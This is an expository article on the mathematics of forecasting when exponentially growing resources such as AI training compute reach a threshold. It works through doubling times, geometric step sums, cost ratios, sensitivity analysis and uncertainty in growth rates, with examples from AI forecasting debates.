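# Forecasting with exponentially growing costs: how doubling times determine the time to a threshold

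## Growth rates, doubling times and the distance to a threshold

Many forecasts estimate when an event will happen from the growth of a resource it depends on, such as money, computing power or research effort. The forecaster estimates how much of the resource the event requires, then calculates when the supply will reach that level. The calculation uses the mathematics of compound interest, which appears on Babylonian clay tablets from about 2000 BCE in an exercise on how long a loan takes to double. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it heavily. The computing power that goes into the largest AI models has grown by roughly the same multiple each year for a decade, and each further gain in what the models can do has tended to require a multiple of the resources needed for the last one.

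Suppose a milestone requires a million times as much of a resource as anyone has today. If the supply doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold in ten years and about 1,049,000-fold in twenty, so the milestone arrives just before the end of year twenty. If the supply doubles every six months, the milestone takes about ten years. In both cases, the supply is about a thousandth of what is required halfway through the period, and half the required amount one doubling before the end. Absolute amounts are a poor guide to how much time is left, so forecasters count in multiples.

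### The basic formula

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a factor of a million is six orders of magnitude. The threshold is the level of the resource at which the milestone counts as reached. The distance, D, is the gap between the present level and the threshold, measured in orders of magnitude or in doublings. The growth rate, g, is how fast the resource grows, measured either as a yearly multiple or in orders of magnitude per year. The doubling time, d, is the time the resource takes to double.

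Let L be the present level, H the threshold and m the yearly multiple. After T years the resource has reached L × m^T, and the milestone arrives when that equals H:

L × m^T = H

Dividing both sides by L and taking logarithms to base ten gives

T × log(m) = log(H/L)

The right-hand side is the distance in orders of magnitude, and log(m) is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Hence

T = D / g

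The same result in doublings is

T = (number of doublings) × d

A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, because 2 to the power 3.32 is about 10. A millionfold increase is six tenfold increases, so it takes 19.9 doublings, or 10.0 years if the doubling time is six months and 19.9 years if it is twelve months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI, describes the last step of that forecast as "a matter of simple division".

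By the same formula, if the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the wait grows by 1/g years, however long it was to begin with. At 2x a year, a wait of 19.9 years becomes 23.3. A mistake about the growth rate changes the whole wait in proportion, so if the doubling time is 18 months rather than 12, the 19.9 years become 29.9. The further away the threshold is, the more the growth rate matters relative to the threshold's exact value.

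### Converting between units

Published growth figures come as yearly multiples (m), doubling times in years (d) or orders of magnitude per year (g). The conversions are g = log₁₀(m) and d = 0.301/g, where 0.301 is log₁₀(2).

| Yearly multiple | OOM per year | Doubling time | Years per OOM | Years for a factor of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.15 | 24.7 months | 6.8 | 41.1 |
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 3.3 | 19.9 |
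| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Yearly multiples are easy to misread. Growth of 10x a year only about halves the time to the threshold compared with 3x a year, from 12.6 years to 6.0, though it sounds more than three times as fast. Orders of magnitude per year are the safer unit for comparison, since the time to the threshold is inversely proportional to them.

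A common shortcut for estimating doubling time is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well for interest and population, which grow by a few percent a year, but badly at the rates common in computing. Growth of 10x a year is an increase of 900 percent, so the shortcut gives a doubling time of less than a month, while the true figure is 3.6 months.

An analyst can estimate a doubling time from two measurements at different dates by converting the ratio between them into a number of doublings and dividing the elapsed time by that number. The same arithmetic can check a published trend. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models since 2020 at 5x a year and the total increase at about 10,000-fold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model. Growth of 5x a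 year is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase, which is four orders of magnitude, takes 5.7 years, which fits the period.

### Resources that are products of several factors

A resource is often the product of parts that grow separately. The computing power a company can buy, for instance, is its spending multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. If spending doubles while a dollar comes to buy twice as much, computing power quadruples. Logarithms turn products into sums, so growth rates in orders of magnitude per year simply add:

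g (total) = g (part 1) + g (part 2) + ...

When two exponentially growing quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Doubling time is inversely proportional to growth rate, so the reciprocals of the doubling times also add: 1/d = 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d is the doubling time of the product and d₁ and d₂ are those of the two quantities. For example, if each quantity doubles every twelve months, their product doubles every six months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use both rules in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

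For AI, the physical part of the product is training compute. It grows when developers spend more on chips, when chips deliver more computation per dollar, and when training runs last longer. The other part is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same result with less compute. Ho and colleagues count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, the same model would need about 1,000 in 2024.

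One can also measure progress by how much more capable models become at a fixed compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many benchmarks on a common scale, estimates both this gain and the compute savings. Threshold forecasts mostly need the estimate of compute savings, because it is in the same units as the resource.

Conversion also makes estimates of algorithmic progress easier to compare. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three: a halving of required compute every eight months, a gain of about 4x a year, and a gain of about 3x a year. These correspond to similar halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. Other estimates vary more, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3x to 60x a year.

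Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains it as the increase in raw computation that would have produced the same performance without new algorithms. A forecaster can either keep the threshold fixed and count better algorithms as faster growth in effective compute, or use raw compute and lower the threshold each year as algorithms improve. Both methods give the same date, but combining them would count algorithmic progress twice.

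*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates the growth of effective compute from three yearly multiples. The table adds the conversions.

| Factor | Yearly multiple | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar of hardware | 1.5x | 0.176 | 20.5 months |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5x | 0.398 | 9.1 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 0.477 | 7.6 months |
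| Effective compute (product) | 11.25x | 1.051 | 3.4 months |

Genewein and colleagues round the product down to 10x a year and warn that the uncertainties of the three factors also compound. At the unrounded rate, a millionfold increase takes 5.7 years. The growth rates add, so the total can be divided among the factors. Algorithms supply about 45 percent, investment 38 percent and hardware 17 percent. If investment stayed level while the other two factors kept their pace, growth would fall to 4.5x a year and a millionfold increase would take 9.2 years.

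That last calculation assumes the factors are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gain it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to changes in method whose savings grow with the scale of training. Much of the measured algorithmic progress may therefore be a by-product of rising compute budgets rather than the result of a long series of separate innovations, and it would then slow down if growth in those budgets did. The rates would still add up correctly in any given year, but a forecaster who lowered the investment rate and left the algorithmic rate at 3x would get too early a date.

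### What the forecaster has to supply

The formula needs a threshold, a present level and a path of growth between them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a model for forecasting AI milestones, gives a simple example. In December 2025 the revenue of the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1x a year. The example's threshold is $100 trillion, which is on the scale of the world economy. To reach it, revenue would have to grow by a factor of 5,000, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. At the current rate of 0.61 orders of magnitude per year, that would take 6.0 years, until the end of 2031.

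All three inputs are open to challenge. The forecasters themselves point out that it is unclear what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI. A threshold of $10 trillion would bring the date forward by 1.6 years. The present level of revenue is a rough figure. The assumption of steady growth is the most doubtful, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

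Some forecasters set the threshold by what AI systems can do, and the most common measure of this is the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI models, introduced the measure, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on its own. The *AI Futures* forecasters extrapolate METR's series and then guess which time horizon would let an AI system replace a company's whole programming staff.

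Equal distances on a measure of this kind need not be equally hard to cover. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time between 3 and 30 minutes would be weak evidence for the same doubling time beyond 30 minutes.

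The present level can also be surprisingly uncertain. In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The two ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so at a doubling time of seven months, the date of any later threshold differs by about 25 months between them. The problem persists with newer tests. The full title of the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

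How much a measurement error matters depends on the growth rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found a doubling time of about seven months. They argued that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade AI agents would still be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The formula supports this, since a tenfold increase at that pace takes 23 months. An error of 23 months is serious in a two-year forecast but tolerable in a ten-year one.

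The assumed path of growth is harder to defend than the starting value or the threshold, because it covers years for which there are no data. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an early 2026 update to the series, estimates that time horizons are growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x a year before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. At the old rate, the threshold is about twice as many years away as at the new one, and if growth does slow, neither estimate will be right.

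Growth rates could fall or rise. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that the inputs to AI progress "won't keep growing at the same rates forever", because chip production, investment and energy supply all have limits. It also notes that AI systems may speed up AI research, which would increase growth. The steps toward the milestone may also become longer or shorter, independently of the supply of resources.

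The formula T = D/g assumes a constant growth rate. If the rate varies, the milestone arrives when the yearly growth rates, in orders of magnitude, add up to the distance D. At a constant 10x a year, the millionfold increase takes six years. If the growth rate halves after three years, to 0.5 orders of magnitude per year, the remaining three orders of magnitude take six more years, for a total of nine. If the rate instead doubles after three years, to two orders of magnitude per year, the remainder takes one and a half years, for a total of four and a half. Halving the rate therefore delays the milestone by three years, while doubling it brings the milestone forward by only one and a half.

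## How total time changes when each step takes longer or shorter than the last

When growth speeds up or slows down, the time to reach a threshold is easiest to calculate in steps. The forecaster divides the distance into equal parts, such as orders of magnitude, estimates how long each part will take, and adds up the times. If growth is constant, every step takes equally long and the total is D/g, but a modest difference between one step and the next can produce a very different total.

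The table shows five scenarios for reaching a threshold six orders of magnitude away. In each, the first order of magnitude takes one year.

| Pattern | Length of each step (years) | First three steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Each half a year longer than the last | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Each 1.5 times as long as the last | 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
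| Each twice as long as the last | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 7.0 | 63.0 |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

If the first step takes one year, the second takes 1.5 years whether each step is half a year longer than the last or 1.5 times as long. After three steps the two totals differ by only three months, so a forecaster with data on two or three steps could hardly tell which pattern applied. After six steps they differ by more than seven years. If each step takes twice as long as the last, the first three steps take seven years and the next three take 56. The sixth step alone takes longer than the first five combined.

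If each step takes longer than the last by a fixed amount a, the total for n steps is n × t₁ + a × n(n − 1)/2, where t₁ is the length of the first step. This total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the first step takes one year and each later step takes half a year longer than the last, twelve steps take 45 years. The total grows much faster if each step is longer than the last by a fixed factor. With the same first step, twelve steps take 258 years if each is 1.5 times as long as the last, and 4,095 years if each is twice as long.

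### The geometric sum

The step ratio, r, is how many times longer each step takes than the one before. If r stays the same throughout, the steps last t₁, t₁r, t₁r² and so on, and the total is

T = t₁ × (1 + r + r² + ... + r^(n−1))

Multiplying both sides by r shifts every term along by one place. Subtracting the original sum then cancels everything except the two ends, which leaves (r − 1)T = t₁(r^n − 1), or

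T = t₁ × (r^n − 1) / (r − 1)

With t₁ = 1, r = 2 and n = 6, the formula gives (64 − 1)/1 = 63 years. It fails at r = 1 because it would divide by zero, but the steps are then equal, so the total is n × t₁.

The value of r depends on the size of the steps. Forecasters often state it per doubling. An order of magnitude contains 3.32 doublings, so the ratio per order of magnitude is the ratio per doubling raised to the power 3.32. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, each order of magnitude takes about 30% less. If the first order of magnitude takes a year, all six then take 3.0 years, compared with 4.7 years when the 10% reduction applies to whole orders of magnitude.

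Solving the sum for n shows how the resource grows over time. After T years it has grown by a factor of

(1 + (r − 1)T/t₁)^(1/log₁₀ r)

For r = 2 and a first step of one year, this is (1 + T) to the power 3.32. When steps lengthen, growth therefore follows a power of time, which is slower than any exponential but never stops. Groth, Koch and Steger, in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, argue that economists should treat such paths as a regular form of growth. On these paths, the growth rate declines at a rate proportional to the growth rate itself, so the decline becomes gentler as growth slows. Economic models usually allow only exponential growth or stagnation, but Groth and colleagues found a continuous range of paths between the two when they set population growth to zero in three standard models.

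### The limit when steps shorten

When r is below 1, r^n shrinks toward zero as the number of steps rises. The total therefore approaches a ceiling that it can never exceed:

T < t₁ / (1 − r)

If the first step takes a year and each later step is 10% shorter than the one before, the total time stays below ten years, however many steps it takes to reach the threshold. Six steps take 4.7 years, twelve take 7.2 and twenty-four take 9.2.

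This result appears in early models of AI systems that improve their own hardware. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a simple version that it credits to Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do all the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computer speed becomes infinite in the model. In Solomonoff's 1985 paper, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, growth becomes infinite 11 years after AI systems join human computer scientists.

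The same ceiling became a point of dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. One of the forecasts behind it used a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 4.5 months, so the ceiling is 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that even a time horizon starting at a nanosecond would reach a trillion years within that period. Titotal accepted that such a curve might work as an approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence that it fit the data. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic had raised moved one median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029.

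Total time can grow without limit even when each step is shorter than the last. Suppose the steps take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on. The first six take only 2.5 years, about half as long as six steps that shrink by 10% each. But later steps shrink by smaller and smaller percentages, and the total has no upper bound. It passes ten years after about 12,400 steps. Forethought works out the exact borderline, which lies just beyond this series. Steps of 1/n years shrink slightly too slowly for the total to have a ceiling, while steps of 1/n^1.01 years shrink fast enough. Nobody could distinguish these two series by measurement. A forecaster who concludes that a threshold must arrive by some date, however many steps away it is, has therefore assumed something about steps far beyond the data.

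A minimum step length also removes the upper limit on total time. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, the first four still take 3.75 years, but each one after that adds a quarter of a year, so a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings, takes 7.75 years. Once the minimum applies, growth is exponential again, and the time to a threshold depends on how many doublings it takes to get there. Forethought thinks such minimums are likely in AI research, where developing a new generation of chipmaking equipment takes decades and designing a better training method takes months. AI systems might shorten both by a large factor, but probably not to nearly zero.

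The time world economic output took to double tended to shorten for almost two thousand years, then lengthened. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doubling times, starting from the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last of these ending in 1975. On average, each doubling took about 0.55 times as long as the one before. Extending the series at that ratio from 1975 gives a remaining total of 15 × 0.55/(1 − 0.55), or about 18 years, so output would have become infinite around 1993. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had pointed out this implication of accelerating growth in 1960, as Open Philanthropy recounts. In fact the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took even longer, and nothing in the previous eight doubling times had indicated when the trend would end.

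### Why each step may cost a multiple of the last

The step ratio depends on how quickly the budget and the cost of progress grow. The cost ratio, k, is each step's cost divided by the cost of the step before.

In some fields, the structure of the problem determines the cost ratio. If a chess program has ten possible moves to consider at each turn, it must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead, a hundred times as many. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the width of the blocks takes about eight times as much computation. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* finds the same structure in the search for useful combinations, since each added component multiplies the number of combinations to try. Good rules for discarding unpromising options reduce the cost ratio, but each step usually still takes a multiple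 of the work of the last.

For research in general, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "law of logarithmic returns". In a field with many unrelated problems, researchers tend to solve the ones that need the fewest resources first, and total progress rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources used. Each equal gain then needs a fixed multiple of the resources the last one needed, so exponentially growing resources yield steady progress. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred the same law in 1978 from the observation that first-rate discoveries came at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially.

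Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) argues that this should be the default expectation. If ten early psychologists made ten textbook-worthy discoveries in one generation, nobody would expect a hundred thousand psychologists to make a hundred thousand. This is a good argument against proportional returns, but it doesn't show that returns are logarithmic rather than diminishing in some other way. Cotton-Barratt himself expects higher returns at the start of a field and lower ones near its end. He cites a study that found progress rose with the square root of the number of contributors in young fields, and with the logarithm of that number in mature ones.

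The result also depends on how the forecaster measures progress. Rescher's measures require a judgment about which findings are important, and a reviewer of his later book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubted that citation frequency, one of his indicators, could settle that question. In chess, as Forethought notes, the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same improvement is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. The choice of scale does not affect the predicted date for reaching a given strength if the forecaster uses the true cost of every step. It does matter when the forecaster extrapolates from a constant cost ratio, because a ratio that is constant on one scale generally varies on another.

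### From cost and budget to step time

Suppose each step costs k times as much as the last, and spending accumulates over the years until it covers the cost. After several steps, each further step multiplies the total cost, and therefore the total spending needed, by about k.

With a flat yearly budget, total spending is proportional to time, and each step takes k times as long as the last. If the budget starts near zero and rises by the same amount every year, total spending grows with the square of time, so each step takes √k times as long as the last.

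An exponentially growing budget behaves differently. Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, worked out how long a fixed stock of a resource lasts when consumption grows by the same percentage each year. The same formula gives the time for growing spending to reach a total cost S:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gS/b)

Here b is the yearly budget at the start, ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the natural logarithm of the budget's yearly multiple, which is 1.10 if the budget triples. Once S is large, multiplying it by k adds ln k to the logarithm, so every further step takes

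ln k / g

years. The steps have stopped lengthening, even though each costs k times as much as the last. The logarithms can have any base as long as k and g use the same one, so this is the formula T = D/g applied to a single step.

If k = 10 and the budget triples every year, a step takes 2.30/1.10, or about 2.1 years. The table compares budgets for which the first step takes one year.

| Yearly budget | Length of each step (years), k = 10 | All six steps (years) | Step ratio |
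|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 | 111,111 | 10 |
| Rises by an equal amount each year, from zero | 1, 2.3, 7.2, 23, 72, 228 | 333 | settles at 3.2 |
| Triples every year | 1, 1.9, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | 11.2 | settles at 1 |

The cost ratio k also matters far less when the budget grows exponentially, because it appears inside a logarithm. Raising k from 10 to 20 lengthens each step from 2.1 to 2.7 years if the budget triples yearly. If the budget is flat, the same increase lengthens the total time for the six steps from 111,000 years to about 3.4 million.

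All this assumes that a project can accumulate partial progress. Some steps need all their funding at once, such as a training run that must finish within a year on the hardware available. The yearly budget must then grow k-fold from one step to the next. If the budget grows exponentially at rate g, each step still takes ln k / g. If it rises by equal amounts each year, each step now takes k times as long as the last, and if it stays flat, the project can never afford the next step.

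Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a similar result for algorithmic progress from an economic model of research. In their model, better algorithms become harder to find as existing ones improve, and the main input is the computing power developers use for experiments. If that input grows exponentially, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles, after a transition lasting months, at a fixed proportion of the input's growth rate. The proportion depends on how much running more experiments helps and how quickly ideas become harder to find. As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, the result holds only if computing power, rather than researchers' labour, is the bottleneck.

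*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides data for checking the step-time formula. Across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and the computing power in use grew 38% a year. A tenfold increase at that pace takes 7.1 years, so the formula gives 34 points a year, compared with an actual average of 37.6. For weather forecasts by the US government, each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and computing power grew 48% a year, or tenfold every 5.9 years. For three-day forecasts from 1972 to 2017, the formula gives an improvement of 2.6 degrees. The error actually fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0.

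Both cases agree with the formula to within about 10%. The agreement shows that steady progress and exponential growth in computing power are consistent with a constant cost ratio. It is not a successful forecast, because Thompson and colleagues estimated the gain per tenfold increase in computing power from the same history. They expect progress in such fields to slow if computing power grows more slowly. By the formula, if computing power for chess had grown tenfold every 14 years instead of every seven, ratings would have risen about half as fast.

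Each step takes ln k / g, where k is the cost ratio and g is the budget's growth rate, so steps lengthen if k rises or g falls. If k stays constant, a step ratio of 1.5 means that g falls by a third from each step to the next, and a step ratio of 0.9 means that g rises by 11%.

### Fast growth followed by slow growth

If output grows exponentially, spending a constant share of it on research gives an exponentially growing research budget, as The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out. With a constant share, the budget grows only as fast as output. A field whose budget grows faster takes a rising share of output, which Cotton-Barratt notes cannot continue indefinitely. Once the budget's growth slows to the economy's rate, each step could take much longer. With a cost ratio of 10, a budget that triples yearly completes a step in 2.1 years, while one that grows 3%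 a year needs 78.

The simplest model of such a change has a single break. The resource grows at rate g₁ until it has covered a distance D₁, and then at the slower rate g₂. The total time is

T = D₁/g₁ + (D − D₁)/g₂

Without the break, the total would have been D/g₁. The difference between the two is the delay:

delay = (D − D₁) × (1/g₂ − 1/g₁)

The second bracket is the extra time each order of magnitude takes after the break, so the delay is proportional to the distance remaining at the break. In the earlier example, growth falls from 1 to 0.5 orders of magnitude per year after three years. The table extends this example to other distances.

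| Distance to threshold (OOM) | Without the break (years) | With the break (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

The slowdown doesn't delay nearby thresholds, because the resource reaches them before it begins. For very distant thresholds, almost the whole wait falls in the slow period, so the total time approaches twice what it would have been without the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern when they apply a slowdown in computing growth to AI time horizons, with longer horizons delayed more.

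A break also lengthens the delay caused by earlier errors. If the threshold is one order of magnitude higher than the forecaster thought, the milestone arrives one year later at the fast rate and two years later at the slow rate. Overestimating the present level has the same effect, because the resource then has further to grow than forecast when the slowdown begins. Each additional year of fast growth before the break replaces g₁/g₂ years of slow growth, so it brings the milestone forward by g₁/g₂ − 1 years. That is one year in the table's example, but nine years if growth falls to a tenth of its former rate.

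A forecaster can see growth slowing when steps lengthen gradually. But the data before a sudden break are identical to those from constant growth, so any estimate of when the break will happen has to use evidence from outside the trend, such as limits on money or energy.

### Which assumptions move the date most

The sensitivity of a forecast is how far its date moves when one assumption changes. With constant growth, the time T equals the distance D divided by the growth rate g. For small errors, the proportional change in T is the proportional change in D minus the proportional change in g. If the forecast is six years, a 10% longer distance increases it to 6.6 years, and a 10% lower growth rate increases it to 6.7.

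The two percentages have similar effects but correspond to very different mistakes. Ten percent of six orders of magnitude is 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the forecaster would have to be wrong about the threshold by a factor of four. Under constant growth, even a large error in the threshold therefore changes a distant date only slightly.

The balance changes with other step ratios. The table again uses six steps, with the first taking one year, and changes one assumption at a time.

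| Step ratio | Total (years) | Threshold one OOM further | First step 10% longer | Step ratio 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 (+4%) | 3.2 (+10%) | 3.4 (+17%) |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 5.2 (+11%) | 5.2 (+10%) | 5.9 (+25%) |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 (+17%) | 6.6 (+10%) | 7.7 (+29%) |
| 1.5 | 20.8 | 32.2 (+55%) | 22.9 (+10%) | 29.5 (+42%) |
| 2 | 63.0 | 127.0 (+102%) | 69.3 (+10%) | 93.7 (+49%) |

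An error in the first step changes the total by the same proportion at any step ratio, because every later step is a multiple of the first. Moving the threshold one order of magnitude further adds one more step, of length t₁ × r^n. When steps lengthen, the added step is the longest. At r = 2, it takes 64 years, more than the previous six steps combined, so a tenfold error in the threshold roughly doubles the wait. The argument that large errors in the threshold do little harm therefore applies to constant growth but not to lengthening steps.

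When steps shorten, an additional step is the shortest of all. At r = 0.7, which is roughly what results when each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a threshold a million times higher than expected delays the date by only four months, from 2.9 to 3.3 years. The forecast depends almost entirely on r and the length of the first step. For distant thresholds, the total is close to the ceiling, t₁/(1 − r), which rises rapidly as r approaches 1. With a first step of one year, the ceiling is 5 years at r = 0.8, 10 years at 0.9, 20 years at 0.95 and 100 years at 0.99. Titotal therefore considers the rate at which doublings shorten one of the most influential parameters in the *AI 2027* forecast. The forecast originally fixed this rate at 10%, with no allowance for error.

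The step ratio r is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. One completed step is enough to estimate t₁, but estimating r requires at least two, and an error in r compounds with each later step. If the first step takes one year, the sixth takes 32 years at r = 2 and 52 years at r = 2.2.

Equal errors in r also change the total by unequal amounts. Raising r from 2 to 2.2 adds 31 years, while lowering it to 1.8 removes only 22. If a forecaster thinks 1.8 and 2.2 are equally likely, the average total is 67 years, but putting r = 2 into the formula gives 63.

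## Expected time to a threshold when the growth rate is uncertain

Suppose a threshold is six orders of magnitude away and the resource will grow at a constant but unknown rate, equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1 orders of magnitude per year. The wait is 12 years at the fast rate and 60 at the slow rate, so the expected wait (the probability-weighted average) is 36 years. Averaging the two growth rates first would give 0.3 orders of magnitude per year and a wait of only 20 years.

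The results differ because the time to the threshold is proportional to 1/g. Lowering the growth rate from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 40 years, but raising it to 0.5 removes only eight. By Jensen's inequality, the average of 1/g is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of g. For two equally likely rates, the expected wait is 1/(1 − c²) times the wait at the average rate, where c is the distance of each rate from the average, as a fraction of the average. Here c is two-thirds, so the factor is 1.8. If the two rates were only 10% above and below the average, the expected wait would be just 1% longer.

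Averaging doubling times avoids the error, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time. The two rates correspond to doubling times of 7.2 and 36.1 months, which average 21.7 months, so the expected time for 19.9 doublings is 36 years. Averaging the future level of the resource underestimates the expected wait. That average reaches the threshold after 12.6 years, when the fast path is at twice the threshold but the slow path is at only 18 times today's level and needs another 47 years to reach it.

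### Infinite means and the use of medians

The expected wait is very sensitive to the slowest possible growth rate when that rate is close to zero. If g is equally likely to lie anywhere between a and b, the expected wait is D × ln(b/a)/(b − a) and the median wait is 2D/(a + b). The table applies both formulas with D = 6 orders of magnitude and b = 0.5.

| Slowest possible rate (OOM per year) | Expected wait (years) | Median wait (years) |
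|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 23.5 |
| 0.001 | 75 | 24 |
| 0.0001 | 102 | 24 |
| 0 | infinite | 24 |

Lowering the slowest rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds 27 years to the expected wait, but nobody could measure the difference between the two rates. In the last row, the mean is infinite even though the growth rate is almost certainly above zero, because rates near zero produce enormous waits and are not rare enough to offset them. The mean would be finite if the probability density of g near zero were proportional to g. Any nonzero chance that growth stops for good before the threshold also makes the mean infinite.

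A computer simulation can hide the fact that the true mean is infinite. Averaging the dates from thousands of randomly drawn growth rates always gives a finite number, but in this case the number depends heavily on the slowest rate drawn and does not converge as the number of draws increases.

The median wait is much more stable than the mean wait. A higher growth rate gives a shorter wait, so the median wait is D divided by the median rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast median rather than mean technology costs for a similar reason. In their model, uncertainty about the rate of progress makes the expected cost diverge as the horizon lengthens, and calculating the median does not require an estimate of the variance.

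A median alone gives little information about the spread. In the last row of the table, there is a 10% chance of arrival within 13 years and a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 120 years. With the two equally likely rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the chance of arrival by any date between year 12 and year 60 is 50%, so any of those dates could serve as the median. Forecasters therefore do better to give several percentiles.

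### Random variation around a known trend

Growth may also vary from year to year around an average that the forecaster knows. Suppose a coin toss decides each year whether the resource grows by 0.5 or 0.1 orders of magnitude. Fast and slow years largely offset each other, so the resource takes just over 20 years on average to grow by six orders of magnitude, compared with 36 years if a single toss set the rate for every year.

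A path of this kind is a random walk with drift, where the drift is the average growth rate, g. The date on which it first reaches a given level is its first-passage time. Singpurwalla (2006), in *On competing risk and degradation processes*, uses first-passage times to model when a machine part fails from accumulated damage. If growth varies continuously and s is the standard deviation of a year's growth, the first-passage time has

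mean = D/g

variance = D × s²/g³

The random variation does not change the mean wait. When the resource reaches the threshold, it has grown by exactly D, and its average growth by then is g times the average wait, so the average wait must be D/g. In the coin-toss example, s is 0.2 and the standard deviation of the wait is 3.0 years, compared with 24 years when a single toss fixes the rate forever.

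The standard deviation is s/√(D × g) times the mean wait, so random variation matters proportionally less for distant thresholds. The standard deviation is 15% of the mean wait for a threshold six orders of magnitude away and 7.5% for one 24 orders away. Uncertainty about the average growth rate, g, doesn't shrink this way, because an error in g changes the wait by the same proportion at any distance.

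A simulation that treats uncertainty about the long-run growth rate as yearly variation gives far too narrow a range of dates. If the program draws a new rate for every simulated year, high and low draws offset each other within each run. The program should instead draw the long-run average rate once per run and add yearly variation separately.

The chance of reaching the threshold by year t is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((gt − D)/(s√t)) + e^(2gD/s²) × Φ(−(gt + D)/(s√t))

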